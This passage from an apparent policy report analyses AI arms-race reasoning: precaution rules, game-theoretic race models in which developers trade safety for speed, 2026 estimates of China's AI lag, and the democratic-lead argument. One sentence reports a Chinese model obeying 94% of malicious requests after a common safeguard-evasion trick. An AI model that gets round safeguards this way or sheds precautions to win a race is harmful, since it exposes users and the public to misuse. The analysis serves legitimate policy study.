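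Assuming the worst may also provoke the rival. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to others. If both sides follow Groves's rule, each can point to the other's program as its reason to continue. This objection is more serious when two capable rivals are watching each other. It doesn't apply to the war against Germany, because Germany never started a bomb program.

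A rival can also bluff to exploit the rule of assuming the worst. Early in the nuclear age, the British defense scientist Henry Tizard suggested planting false information about a British atomic weapons program, which did not yet exist, to make the Germans anxious. Preston (2016), in *The Nazi Atomic Bomb*, reports that nothing came of the idea.

Finally, people who will continue whatever they learn have less reason to find out the truth. In the worked example, suppose the chance of a rival victory is 30% and someone could find out for certain whether the rival would win if the program stopped. They would continue only if it would, and their expected loss would fall from 200 to 165. The knowledge is therefore worth 35 to them, but nothing to someone who would continue either way.

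This objection only partly fits Groves. He feared a German bomb and built the intelligence organization that ruled one out. After the war, according to Houghton, American leaders assumed they had years or even decades before a Soviet bomb, and they rebuilt their atomic intelligence without urgency. Fear can evidently make people look harder than complacency does. But what the search found at Strasbourg did not slow the American bomb program.

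### When is precaution reasonable?

Governments and environmentalists have argued since the 1980s over similar rules, known as the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. Turner and Hartzell use Manson's analysis, in which every version of the principle specifies a kind of damage, how much we must know about the threat, and a remedy. In Groves's rule, the damage is a German bomb, the threat justifies action until someone rules it out, and the remedy is to build an American bomb at full speed.

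Manson's objection applies when a mere possibility is enough to trigger the remedy. Turner and Hartzell point out that if the precautionary principle requires too much evidence, it can't be used in the uncertain cases it was meant for. They find no clear threshold for how much evidence to require.

Many supporters of the precautionary principle want people who propose a risky activity to prove that it is safe. Groves instead put the burden of proof on people who might want to stop building a weapon. Anyone who defends a weapons program as a precaution should explain why they apply the principle to the rival's progress but not to the weapon itself.

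The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in 2006, drawing on John Rawls. He thinks maximin is reasonable when people have little reliable information about probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and would otherwise risk an outcome they find unacceptable. The dangers they consider must also be realistic. *There is no core to precaution* disputes his proposal and denies that any single formula can capture precaution.

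Gardiner's conditions still help show what changed during the war. In 1940 nobody could reliably estimate the chance of a German bomb, the physics made it a realistic danger, and a Nazi monopoly would have been intolerable. By the end of 1944 the leaders of the Manhattan Project had much better information, and a German bomb before the end of the war was no longer realistic. The conditions also fail if our own program could cause an equally terrible disaster, because continuing then does not guarantee an acceptable worst case.

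The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle is paralyzing, since both acting and not acting carry risks. But he accepted a limited version for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that people also consider the downsides of the precautions.

A precaution can be smaller than a full-scale program. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds: abstaining from a risky activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the harm and repairing it afterwards. A government that still worried about a distant rival could keep a small research team, protect its designs and pay for better intelligence. Groves was suspicious of Germany and ran a crash program, but someone could share his suspicion and still want to slow down.

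### Can it be dangerous to know where a rival stands?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that accurate information about a rival can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

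Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Each of *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety level, *s*, by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. But if the team would have won anyway, it runs an extra risk of ε, an average loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity both mean less safety.

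If everyone knows every team's capability, safety depends on the gap between the leader and the runner-up. The runner-up could win by taking far fewer precautions, so the leader chooses the highest safety level at which doing this would not be worthwhile for the runner-up. That level is the gap divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster, while a leader who is 1 ahead can be completely safe.

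When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners and the strong ones are more careful. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows. In the first row, public knowledge is the most dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, which means the losing team must be weak too. When teams know both capabilities, being close together is enough for the winner to take risks. Both situations become rarer as the range of capabilities widens, but the chance that both teams are weak falls faster. In the second row, with less enmity and a narrower range, public knowledge is safer than private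 knowledge.

These percentages are averages over all the gaps that might exist. The leader becomes less careful if it learns that the rival is close, but can be safer if it learns that the rival is far behind. The model therefore gives no reason to hide a rival's weakness from the leading team.

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)). The number *m* measures decisiveness, which is how much a small lead matters. With *m* at 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning. With *m* at 6, the same lead gives about 65%. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's chance approaches 100%, which matches the earlier model.

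More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to win them. In the paper's main illustration, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness, *m*, is above 6. Below that, close rivals gain too little from cutting corners, and states that know they are far behind compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect early research to be less decisive than the final stages of a race, so openness about capabilities could help at first and do harm later.

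They apply this to the missile race, and suggest that credible information about Soviet forces, in place of Khrushchev's boasts, might have prevented the American buildup. But by their own figures, the United States had 40 missiles when it learned in 1961 that it was ahead, and more than 1,000 by 1965. The model would predict restraint after that discovery. The model is also about a lack of precautions, which is different from a large arsenal.

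Both models depend on strong assumptions. Each team chooses its safety level once, precautions always slow a team down, and teams can't bargain or leave the race. In the basic versions only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices matter too, everyone takes less care, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. *The IAEA Solution* studies a race in which teams can bargain, and finds that a laggard will sometimes give up one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries.

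Teams in the two race models may be ignorant but are not biased, unlike a team that follows Groves's rule, which treats a distant rival as a close one. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 1 ahead but acts as if the gap were 0.1. It would choose a safety level of 0.1 and accept a 90% chance of disaster, when its actual lead would have let it be completely safe.

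## How far behind the United States is China in AI?

China's best public AI models trail the best American ones by several months. Most broad estimates from 2026 put the gap at four to eight months, but some measures show the two countries almost level, and tests of hacking ability show a much larger gap.

### Three estimates from the spring of 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. V4 Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI (2026) called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested and put it about eight months behind the American frontier.

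CAISI used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a method from exam research that treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ)). CAISI found the values that best fit the scores of 35 models, giving the five fields equal weight. V4 Pro's estimated capability was close to that of GPT-5, which the American company OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

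The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

*China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported a much smaller figure from Stanford University's AI Index. The index used scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points, or 2.7%. The American lead had been more than 300 points in May 2023.

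On Arena's scale, a 39-point lead implies that voters prefer the leading model's answer about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure means very little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6% without any change in voters' preferences.

### How two models can look level and eight months apart

DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026. CAISI ran the same tests on each.

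| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition math) | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition math) | 100% | 97% |
| FrontierScience (expert science questions) | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another programming language, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

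V4 Pro appears equal to GPT-5.5 on math alone, but on CAISI's overall scale it matches GPT-5, which is eight months older than GPT-5.5.

The math tests show such a small difference partly because they are too easy. CAISI's overall scores of 1,260 and 800 imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly 13 times V4 Pro's. On a task V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance, a difference of 43 percentage points. On a task V4 Pro has a 97% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have a 99.8% chance, a difference of less than three points.

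Models can also score higher on public tests because their developers prepared for them or because the questions ended up in the training data. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and kept two of them private.

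CAISI's comparison is still not neutral. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. A simpler problem is that the result depends on how much hacking counts compared with math. CAISI gave them equal weight, and V4 Pro would have looked better if math had counted for more.

### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 had beaten the newest American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at building the visible parts of websites. K3 also finished above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general ranking, and cost 40% less. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise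 Institute, a think tank, titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

The gap had already been shrinking in percentage terms. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put it at 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

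In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) measured K3's lag on two indexes. K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, and between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. The first index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks (multi-step work a model does by itself) and short coding problems, which suited K3. Epoch's method adjusts for the difficulty of each test, but K3's score was preliminary and based on a handful of benchmarks. On a set of difficult math problems, K3 was still behind an OpenAI model from seven months earlier.

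For general ability, the longer estimate is better because it draws on a wider range of skills. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz informally reached a similar estimate of at least four months, with a median guess of six.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports hacking tests run by the British and American governments. In one test, K3 had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts.

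The assessment was preliminary and used few benchmarks. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured what those models could do rather than what the public could get from them.

Britain's AI Security Institute measured open-weight models more fully just before K3. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, was four months behind the frontier on short, specific hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on long attacks. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months. It cautioned that its new result did not show whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that the newest American models made in April.

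The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's results are uneven because Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's models. Such training would have given K3 their general and coding skills but little knowledge of hacking, because Anthropic blocks requests for help with advanced attacks. This is plausible, but K3 would have similar scores if Moonshot had cared more about coding customers than about hacking.

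### What a lag in months leaves out

A lag usually means how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, but it can also mean how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. These two lengths of time can differ a great deal after the leader makes a sudden jump.

scaling01's projection for Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic had announced in April but kept from general release, shows this. K3 was about five months behind looking backward. On the overall Chinese trend, though, a Chinese model would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The trends for Moonshot and Z.AI alone gave a little under nine months.

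Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, show the same pattern. Epoch finds that these models have trailed closed models by four months on average since January 2026, but that the difference in score was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight months to make that improvement.

All of these figures compare announced models. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before the company announced it, and scaling01 suspected in July that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger systems. The true American lead may therefore be longer than the public one. But Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios that Americans would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise. The Axios article, *China's AI advances collide with U.S.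 safety debate*, also reported that in June David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months.

Experts disagreed about which way the gap was moving. In the spring, CAISI's chart showed it widening, the Artificial Analysis index showed it holding steady, and Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that it was narrowing. In late 2025, CAISI had judged an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to be only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's previous model, but seven months later people were arguing about whether Moonshot had caught up.

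### Chips and distillation in late 2026

Moonshot followed K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. The Moonshot model ranked fourth with 55 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) reported that releasing K3.1 Pro as an open model would cut the gap between open and top closed models from 12 points to three.

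By December 4 the same model trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American companies had released stronger models in the preceding six weeks. Anyone who checked the gap in late October and again in early December could have concluded first that China was about to catch up and then that it had fallen well behind.

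American policy may widen the gap further. One target is distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. In an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, McGuire describes developers querying a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of times and training on the replies, which saves them much of the expense of working out how to train such a model. He adds that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. This could be a sign of distillation, but K3 may also have picked it up from the large amount of Claude's writing on the internet.

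*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, but that analysts said distillation was not the only explanation for the companies' progress. Following is also easier than leading, because the leader has already shown which methods are worth trying.

If distillation explains much of China's progress, the American lead is more secure than a lag of a few months suggests. A company that depends on copying American models cannot take the lead that way, and its progress would slow if the American companies slowed down. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation.

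The other target is computing power. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centers abroad. The companies had used these data centers to get around the ban on importing the best chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the companies' plans, who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost overseas computing entirely. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but better defenses against distillation helped delay it, and the new rule could push it into 2027.

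The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* is pessimistic about the firms' prospects. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warns in its headline that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

A company's latest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12 months. Slower releases alone would therefore add only about three months to Moonshot's typical lag, provided each new model was as close to the frontier as before. Less computing power could also make the models worse, which would add to the lag.

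Other Chinese companies could release models in the periods between Moonshot's releases. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American leaders. But the chip rule applies to all the Chinese companies, so they may slow down together. The evidence so far is a delayed model and a forecast from anonymous sources, and nobody has yet measured any widening of the gap due to the rule.

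### What do China's leaders want from AI?

None of these tests show what the Chinese government is trying to achieve. A country can build excellent models without racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person in every field.

Most of the public evidence suggests that China is aiming for wide economic use of AI. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says that a 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan whose main targets were for adoption, with more than 90% of the economy and society to use AI devices and agents by 2030. According to OODA Loop, President Xi Jinping opened a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 by again backing open-source AI and presenting China as a partner to other countries. If the Chinese government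 expected the first superintelligence to decide everything, it would have little reason to let its companies give away their best models.

Some evidence points the other way. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to a technology whose Chinese name can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described general intelligence as the company's aim, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke of developing superintelligence. Open release may also be a strategy for companies that are behind, and China could drop it if its companies took the lead.

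On balance, China's leaders seem mainly to want AI used throughout the economy and a say in the rules for it. This is less reassuring than it would have been in the nuclear case, because German reactor research could not have led to a bomb without an enormous separate industrial effort. But the models and data centers a country builds for its economy are much of what it would need to pursue superintelligence, so China's leaders could change their aim before outsiders noticed.

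In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it, listed as its first recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told reporters that China was racing toward AGI.

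The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's report did not back up that claim, and pointed out basic technical mistakes in the report. The criticism is fair, because evidence that China wants to lead in AI and spends heavily on it doesn't show that its government has a crash program for AGI. The commission could have argued that China might start one and that America should prepare, but that weaker claim would support a smaller American program. Lovely's objection shows that the commission hadn't established that China had a crash program, but it doesn't rule one out.

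### China and Germany compared

The evidence about China differs on almost every point from what the Allies learned about Germany at Strasbourg.

| | Germany, late 1944 | China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Reactor research, with no program to build a bomb | Dozens of companies training and selling powerful models |
| Distance behind | About four years, by Goudsmit's judgment | About four to eight months on most broad measures |
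| Spending | About one five-hundredth of the Manhattan Project's | About one twenty-third of American private investment in AI in 2025, not counting state money |
| Trend | Stalled after the army withdrew in 1942 | Narrowing for much of 2026; uncertain since November |
| Best evidence | Captured private letters | Released models that outsiders can test |
| Time remaining | Five months until surrender | No known end |

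China is therefore a real competitor in AI. Estimates of its position have risen and fallen within a single year, whereas the good evidence about Germany, once it came, all pointed in one direction. The Associated Press's *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the American lead "narrow and fragile".

The two cases are most alike on the question of the rival's intent. Americans who say that China is racing to superintelligence may be projecting their own aims onto China, as the Allies did with Germany. Someone who joined an AI company because of that claim has reason to doubt part of the case for joining, even though China's models are very good.

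Outsiders also know much more about Chinese models than the Allies knew about German physics before Strasbourg. Anyone with enough computers can run and test an open-weight Chinese model, whereas the Allies had no similar way to examine the work of a secret German laboratory. But outsiders can learn nothing about a government's plans from a released model, and only a little about what its developer is working on next.

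### How many months count as "far behind"?

How far behind an eight-month lag puts China depends partly on how fast the technology is moving. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, so seven months now bring about as much progress as 13 months did then. Mowshowitz likewise says that K3 lagged by fewer months than before, but that each month now brings more progress.

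The speed of AI progress supports calling China far behind. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a country eight months behind would have models that can complete tasks only a quarter as long. If AI also speeds up AI research, the leader may pull further ahead. The results on Chrome's flaws suggest that a few months might be enough to gain an ability the rival can't counter. The country with more chips can also run many more copies of its best model.

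The opposite answer is based on what the rival will soon be able to do. After Strasbourg, Vannevar Bush could assure the army that it had a couple of years to spare, but nobody could say the same about China. If American companies froze their models at today's level, Chinese companies would probably match them within a year, and perhaps much sooner. Faster progress doesn't lengthen that time, since the Chinese companies can be moving quickly too. By this standard, a rival eight months behind is close, however large the difference between the two countries' models on a given day.

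The first answer is useful for judging who would have the advantage in a crisis next month, and the second for judging whether it is safe to stop. If the estimate of an eight-month lead is right, an American company could spend three months on extra safety work and still expect to be ahead, but it could not expect that after closing its program for two years. K3's ranking on one index in July implied a lead of six weeks, in which case even three months would be too long.

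## How is the case for a democratic lead in AI put to researchers worried about safety?

The best-known advocates of a democratic lead in AI run AI companies or used to work at them. They write mainly for governments and the public, but their argument also gives researchers who fear AI a reason to help build it.

The argument starts from the claim that powerful AI is coming whatever any one group does. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe, mostly data and computing power, is so simple that if one company doesn't use it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, he expects authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to persuade them to stop.

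Advocates then argue that whoever leads will set the terms for everyone else. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares the stakes to the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition, whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress decades of military progress into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in July 2024 that the world must choose between AI led by the United States and its allies and authoritarian AI, and that "there is no third option" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*).

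Supporters of a lead also argue that it would give more time for safety. Aschenbrenner thinks a country two months ahead would rush, while one two years ahead could delay at dangerous moments. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that a close race would press companies to release models without prudent checks and make governments reluctant to regulate them.

The conclusion for researchers is that careful people should work at the frontier. Anthropic makes this argument in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company describes building a technology it considers dangerous as a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming anyway, it argues, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier so that less careful ones don't have it to themselves.

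Someone could accept the argument up to that conclusion and still decide not to join an AI company. Amodei writes that refusing to sell China chips, chip-making tools and data centers may be the single most important action, and that is mainly work for governments. The case for joining a company also depends on the claim that the people who join will make it more careful or more likely to stay ahead.

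### Democracies first, or careful companies first?

The argument combines two claims, that democracies should reach advanced AI before autocracies and that careful companies should reach it before careless ones, wherever those are based.

News about China is relevant only to the geopolitical claim. If a reliable report showed that Chinese companies were three years behind and had stopped trying, a researcher at Anthropic could still say that another American company would build the same systems with fewer precautions. To test that reply, the researcher would need to know whether Anthropic is more careful than its American competitors, and whether its presence makes them more careful or just faster.

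The two claims can also lead to different choices of employer. Someone who cares only about beating China should work for the fastest American company, but one who cares only about precautions might prefer a careful company in any country.

At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, the Council's Michael Froman told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing, and asked for specific examples. Amodei gives one in his January essay, a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. For some models, it accounts for close to 5% of the cost of answering users' requests. This is decent evidence that the mission is more than marketing, because Anthropic pays for the filter voluntarily. Amodei also fears that competitors will remove their filters to save money.

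Anthropic links the two claims by arguing that Chinese companies are the careless ones. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In tests by CAISI, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures come from a competitor and a rival government, but the difference is too large to dismiss. However, they concern misuse by customers and are weak evidence of whether either country's companies could control a superintelligence.

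### The rival used to be Google

OpenAI's founders first worried about another American company. On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He also suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in the email, which Internal Tech Emails reproduces in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

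Other emails, which came out in the later court case between the two men, show how the feared rival changed. In February 2016 Musk was worried about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He also wrote that it was far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors, which is close to General Groves's rule about Germany.

China came up in July 2017, when Musk forwarded a news story about its plan to lead in AI by 2030. He predicted that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and said this was perhaps "another reason to change course". Greg Brockman, a co-founder, agreed completely and set out a path from a nonprofit to a company and eventually a government project.

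Two months later, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, told Musk that the company structure under discussion could let him become a dictator through AGI, the same danger he feared from DeepMind.

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, which made OpenAI a competitor that a more careful company might want to beat. By 2024 Altman was writing about authoritarian governments. He cited China's 2030 goal, which had alarmed Musk seven years earlier, and told Axios (2024) that Washington was not showing "the level of seriousness that this warrants". After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic wanted the next summit to treat the need for democracies to keep the lead as a central issue.

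The shift from Google to China as the main rival looks suspicious because the work stayed the same, but Brockman and Musk were already discussing China while Google was still their main worry. In that respect, China resembles Japan in 1945, which was also a concern before it became the main reason to continue the bomb program.

Google's position is more awkward for OpenAI. Google seemed far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and OpenAI did not treat that as a reason to slow down. Aschenbrenner points out that Google was competing seriously within about a year and a half, and he warns that China could do the same. He is right that a rival can recover quickly, but if that is a reason to keep going, no lead is ever large enough to justify stopping, and the founders' reason for starting OpenAI could never stop applying.

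### What researchers say when they join and leave

From the beginning, OpenAI used moral arguments to recruit. In 2015 Brockman wanted its public message to appeal to researchers and to be about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". That December, when DeepMind was expected to make large counteroffers, Altman reported that the new staff felt great and were saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. In 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool.

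The argument seems to have persuaded some people. OpenAI offered its founding staff $175,000 each, raised to $275,000 the day after its launch, plus some stock. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. These people gave up money, which is better evidence than a slogan. But this evidence concerns the company claim, with Google as the rival, not China.

The argument is familiar to safety researchers today. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns against building superintelligence, sees the AI safety community as increasingly split. He says one camp considers superintelligence inevitable and therefore wants its own company or country to build it first. He opposes that camp, so its members might describe their views differently.

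Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked on AI risk for a charitable funder, explained in November 2025 why he was joining Anthropic. He gave a double-digit probability that the kind of technology Anthropic was building would destroy humanity's future, but he thought he could do some good there by helping to shape the character of its models. His reason is a version of the company claim, and it would still hold after almost any news from China.

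Some researchers who leave AI companies cite the race as a reason. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had spent four years at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left. He called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. He argued that even if one company wanted to be responsible, others could cut corners to catch up, which pushed everyone to go faster. Adler described much the same situation as Amodei does but drew the opposite conclusion about what to do.

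Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in his public letter that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organization, how hard it was to let values govern actions. In March 2026, Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon because she thought the company had not deliberated enough about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

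Adler objected to the race, Sharma to pressures within the organization, and Kalinowski to what her own side might do. None of the three left because China had turned out to be far behind, so their reasons differ from Rotblat's.

A few public statements can't show how many researchers joined AI companies because of the democratic-lead argument. People also join for the pay, the research problems and the colleagues, and those who stay rarely have to explain why.

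### Who gets to spend the lead?

Critics doubt that companies would use a lead for safety. A writer in Current Affairs argues that AI companies have an incentive to ignore risks they call extreme, because whoever builds the technology first will make a vast fortune. Amodei largely concedes the point about money, calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization finds it very hard to restrain it at all.

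He replies that a bigger lead would make restraint possible. He thinks the democracies could delay China by a few years at most by denying it chips, because China would eventually make its own. They could use that time to build AI more carefully and still beat the autocracies comfortably.

A national lead may not give any one company time for extra safety work, because the companies also compete with one another. Suppose American companies as a group are 18 months ahead of China, but the leading one is only a month ahead of the next. If it alone spends three extra months on safety, it falls two months behind its American competitor. If the law requires all of them to spend three extra months, their order stays the same and the United States is still 15 months ahead of China.

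Amodei acknowledges the race among companies in democracies and wants a common legal framework to handle it. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) goes further, proposing that independent testers examine powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, calls this an important argument to hear from the head of an AI company.

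So far, though, a lead has mostly not produced the safety that advocates promise. The United States has been ahead throughout, and its companies have kept accelerating. METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic's own models were improving about twice as fast as before. Advocates can fairly answer that a lead of a few months is too small to let companies slow down. But a researcher who joins for that reason should also want the testing law passed, because without it a wider lead over China gives no single American company much more room to slow down.

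### Does talking about a race start one?

In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned that the language of a race is risky even if nobody is racing. It can make countries feel insecure and make it harder for them to discuss shared dangers. If a race follows, developers have reason to cut corners on safety, and if somebody wins, power may end up in very few hands.

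*Against Aschenbrenner* makes a similar criticism of *Situational Awareness*. It argues that Aschenbrenner presents his account of national rivalry as a description of the world, but that presenting it this way makes the dangerous world he describes more likely.

Aschenbrenner would reply that China needs no encouragement, because he expects the Chinese Communist Party to see for itself what is at stake as AI companies earn more and build larger data centers. This is plausible, and China set its goal of leading in AI by 2030 before most of the American essays about beating it appeared.

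But critics can point out that in 2024 he wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI, and admitted that he did not know its intentions. He recommended assuming a full-scale Chinese effort anyway. The rest of his argument depends on China trying to build AGI, a forecast he chose to treat as fact. If the United States had acted on that forecast and China had responded, nobody could have told afterward whether he had predicted the race or helped to cause it.

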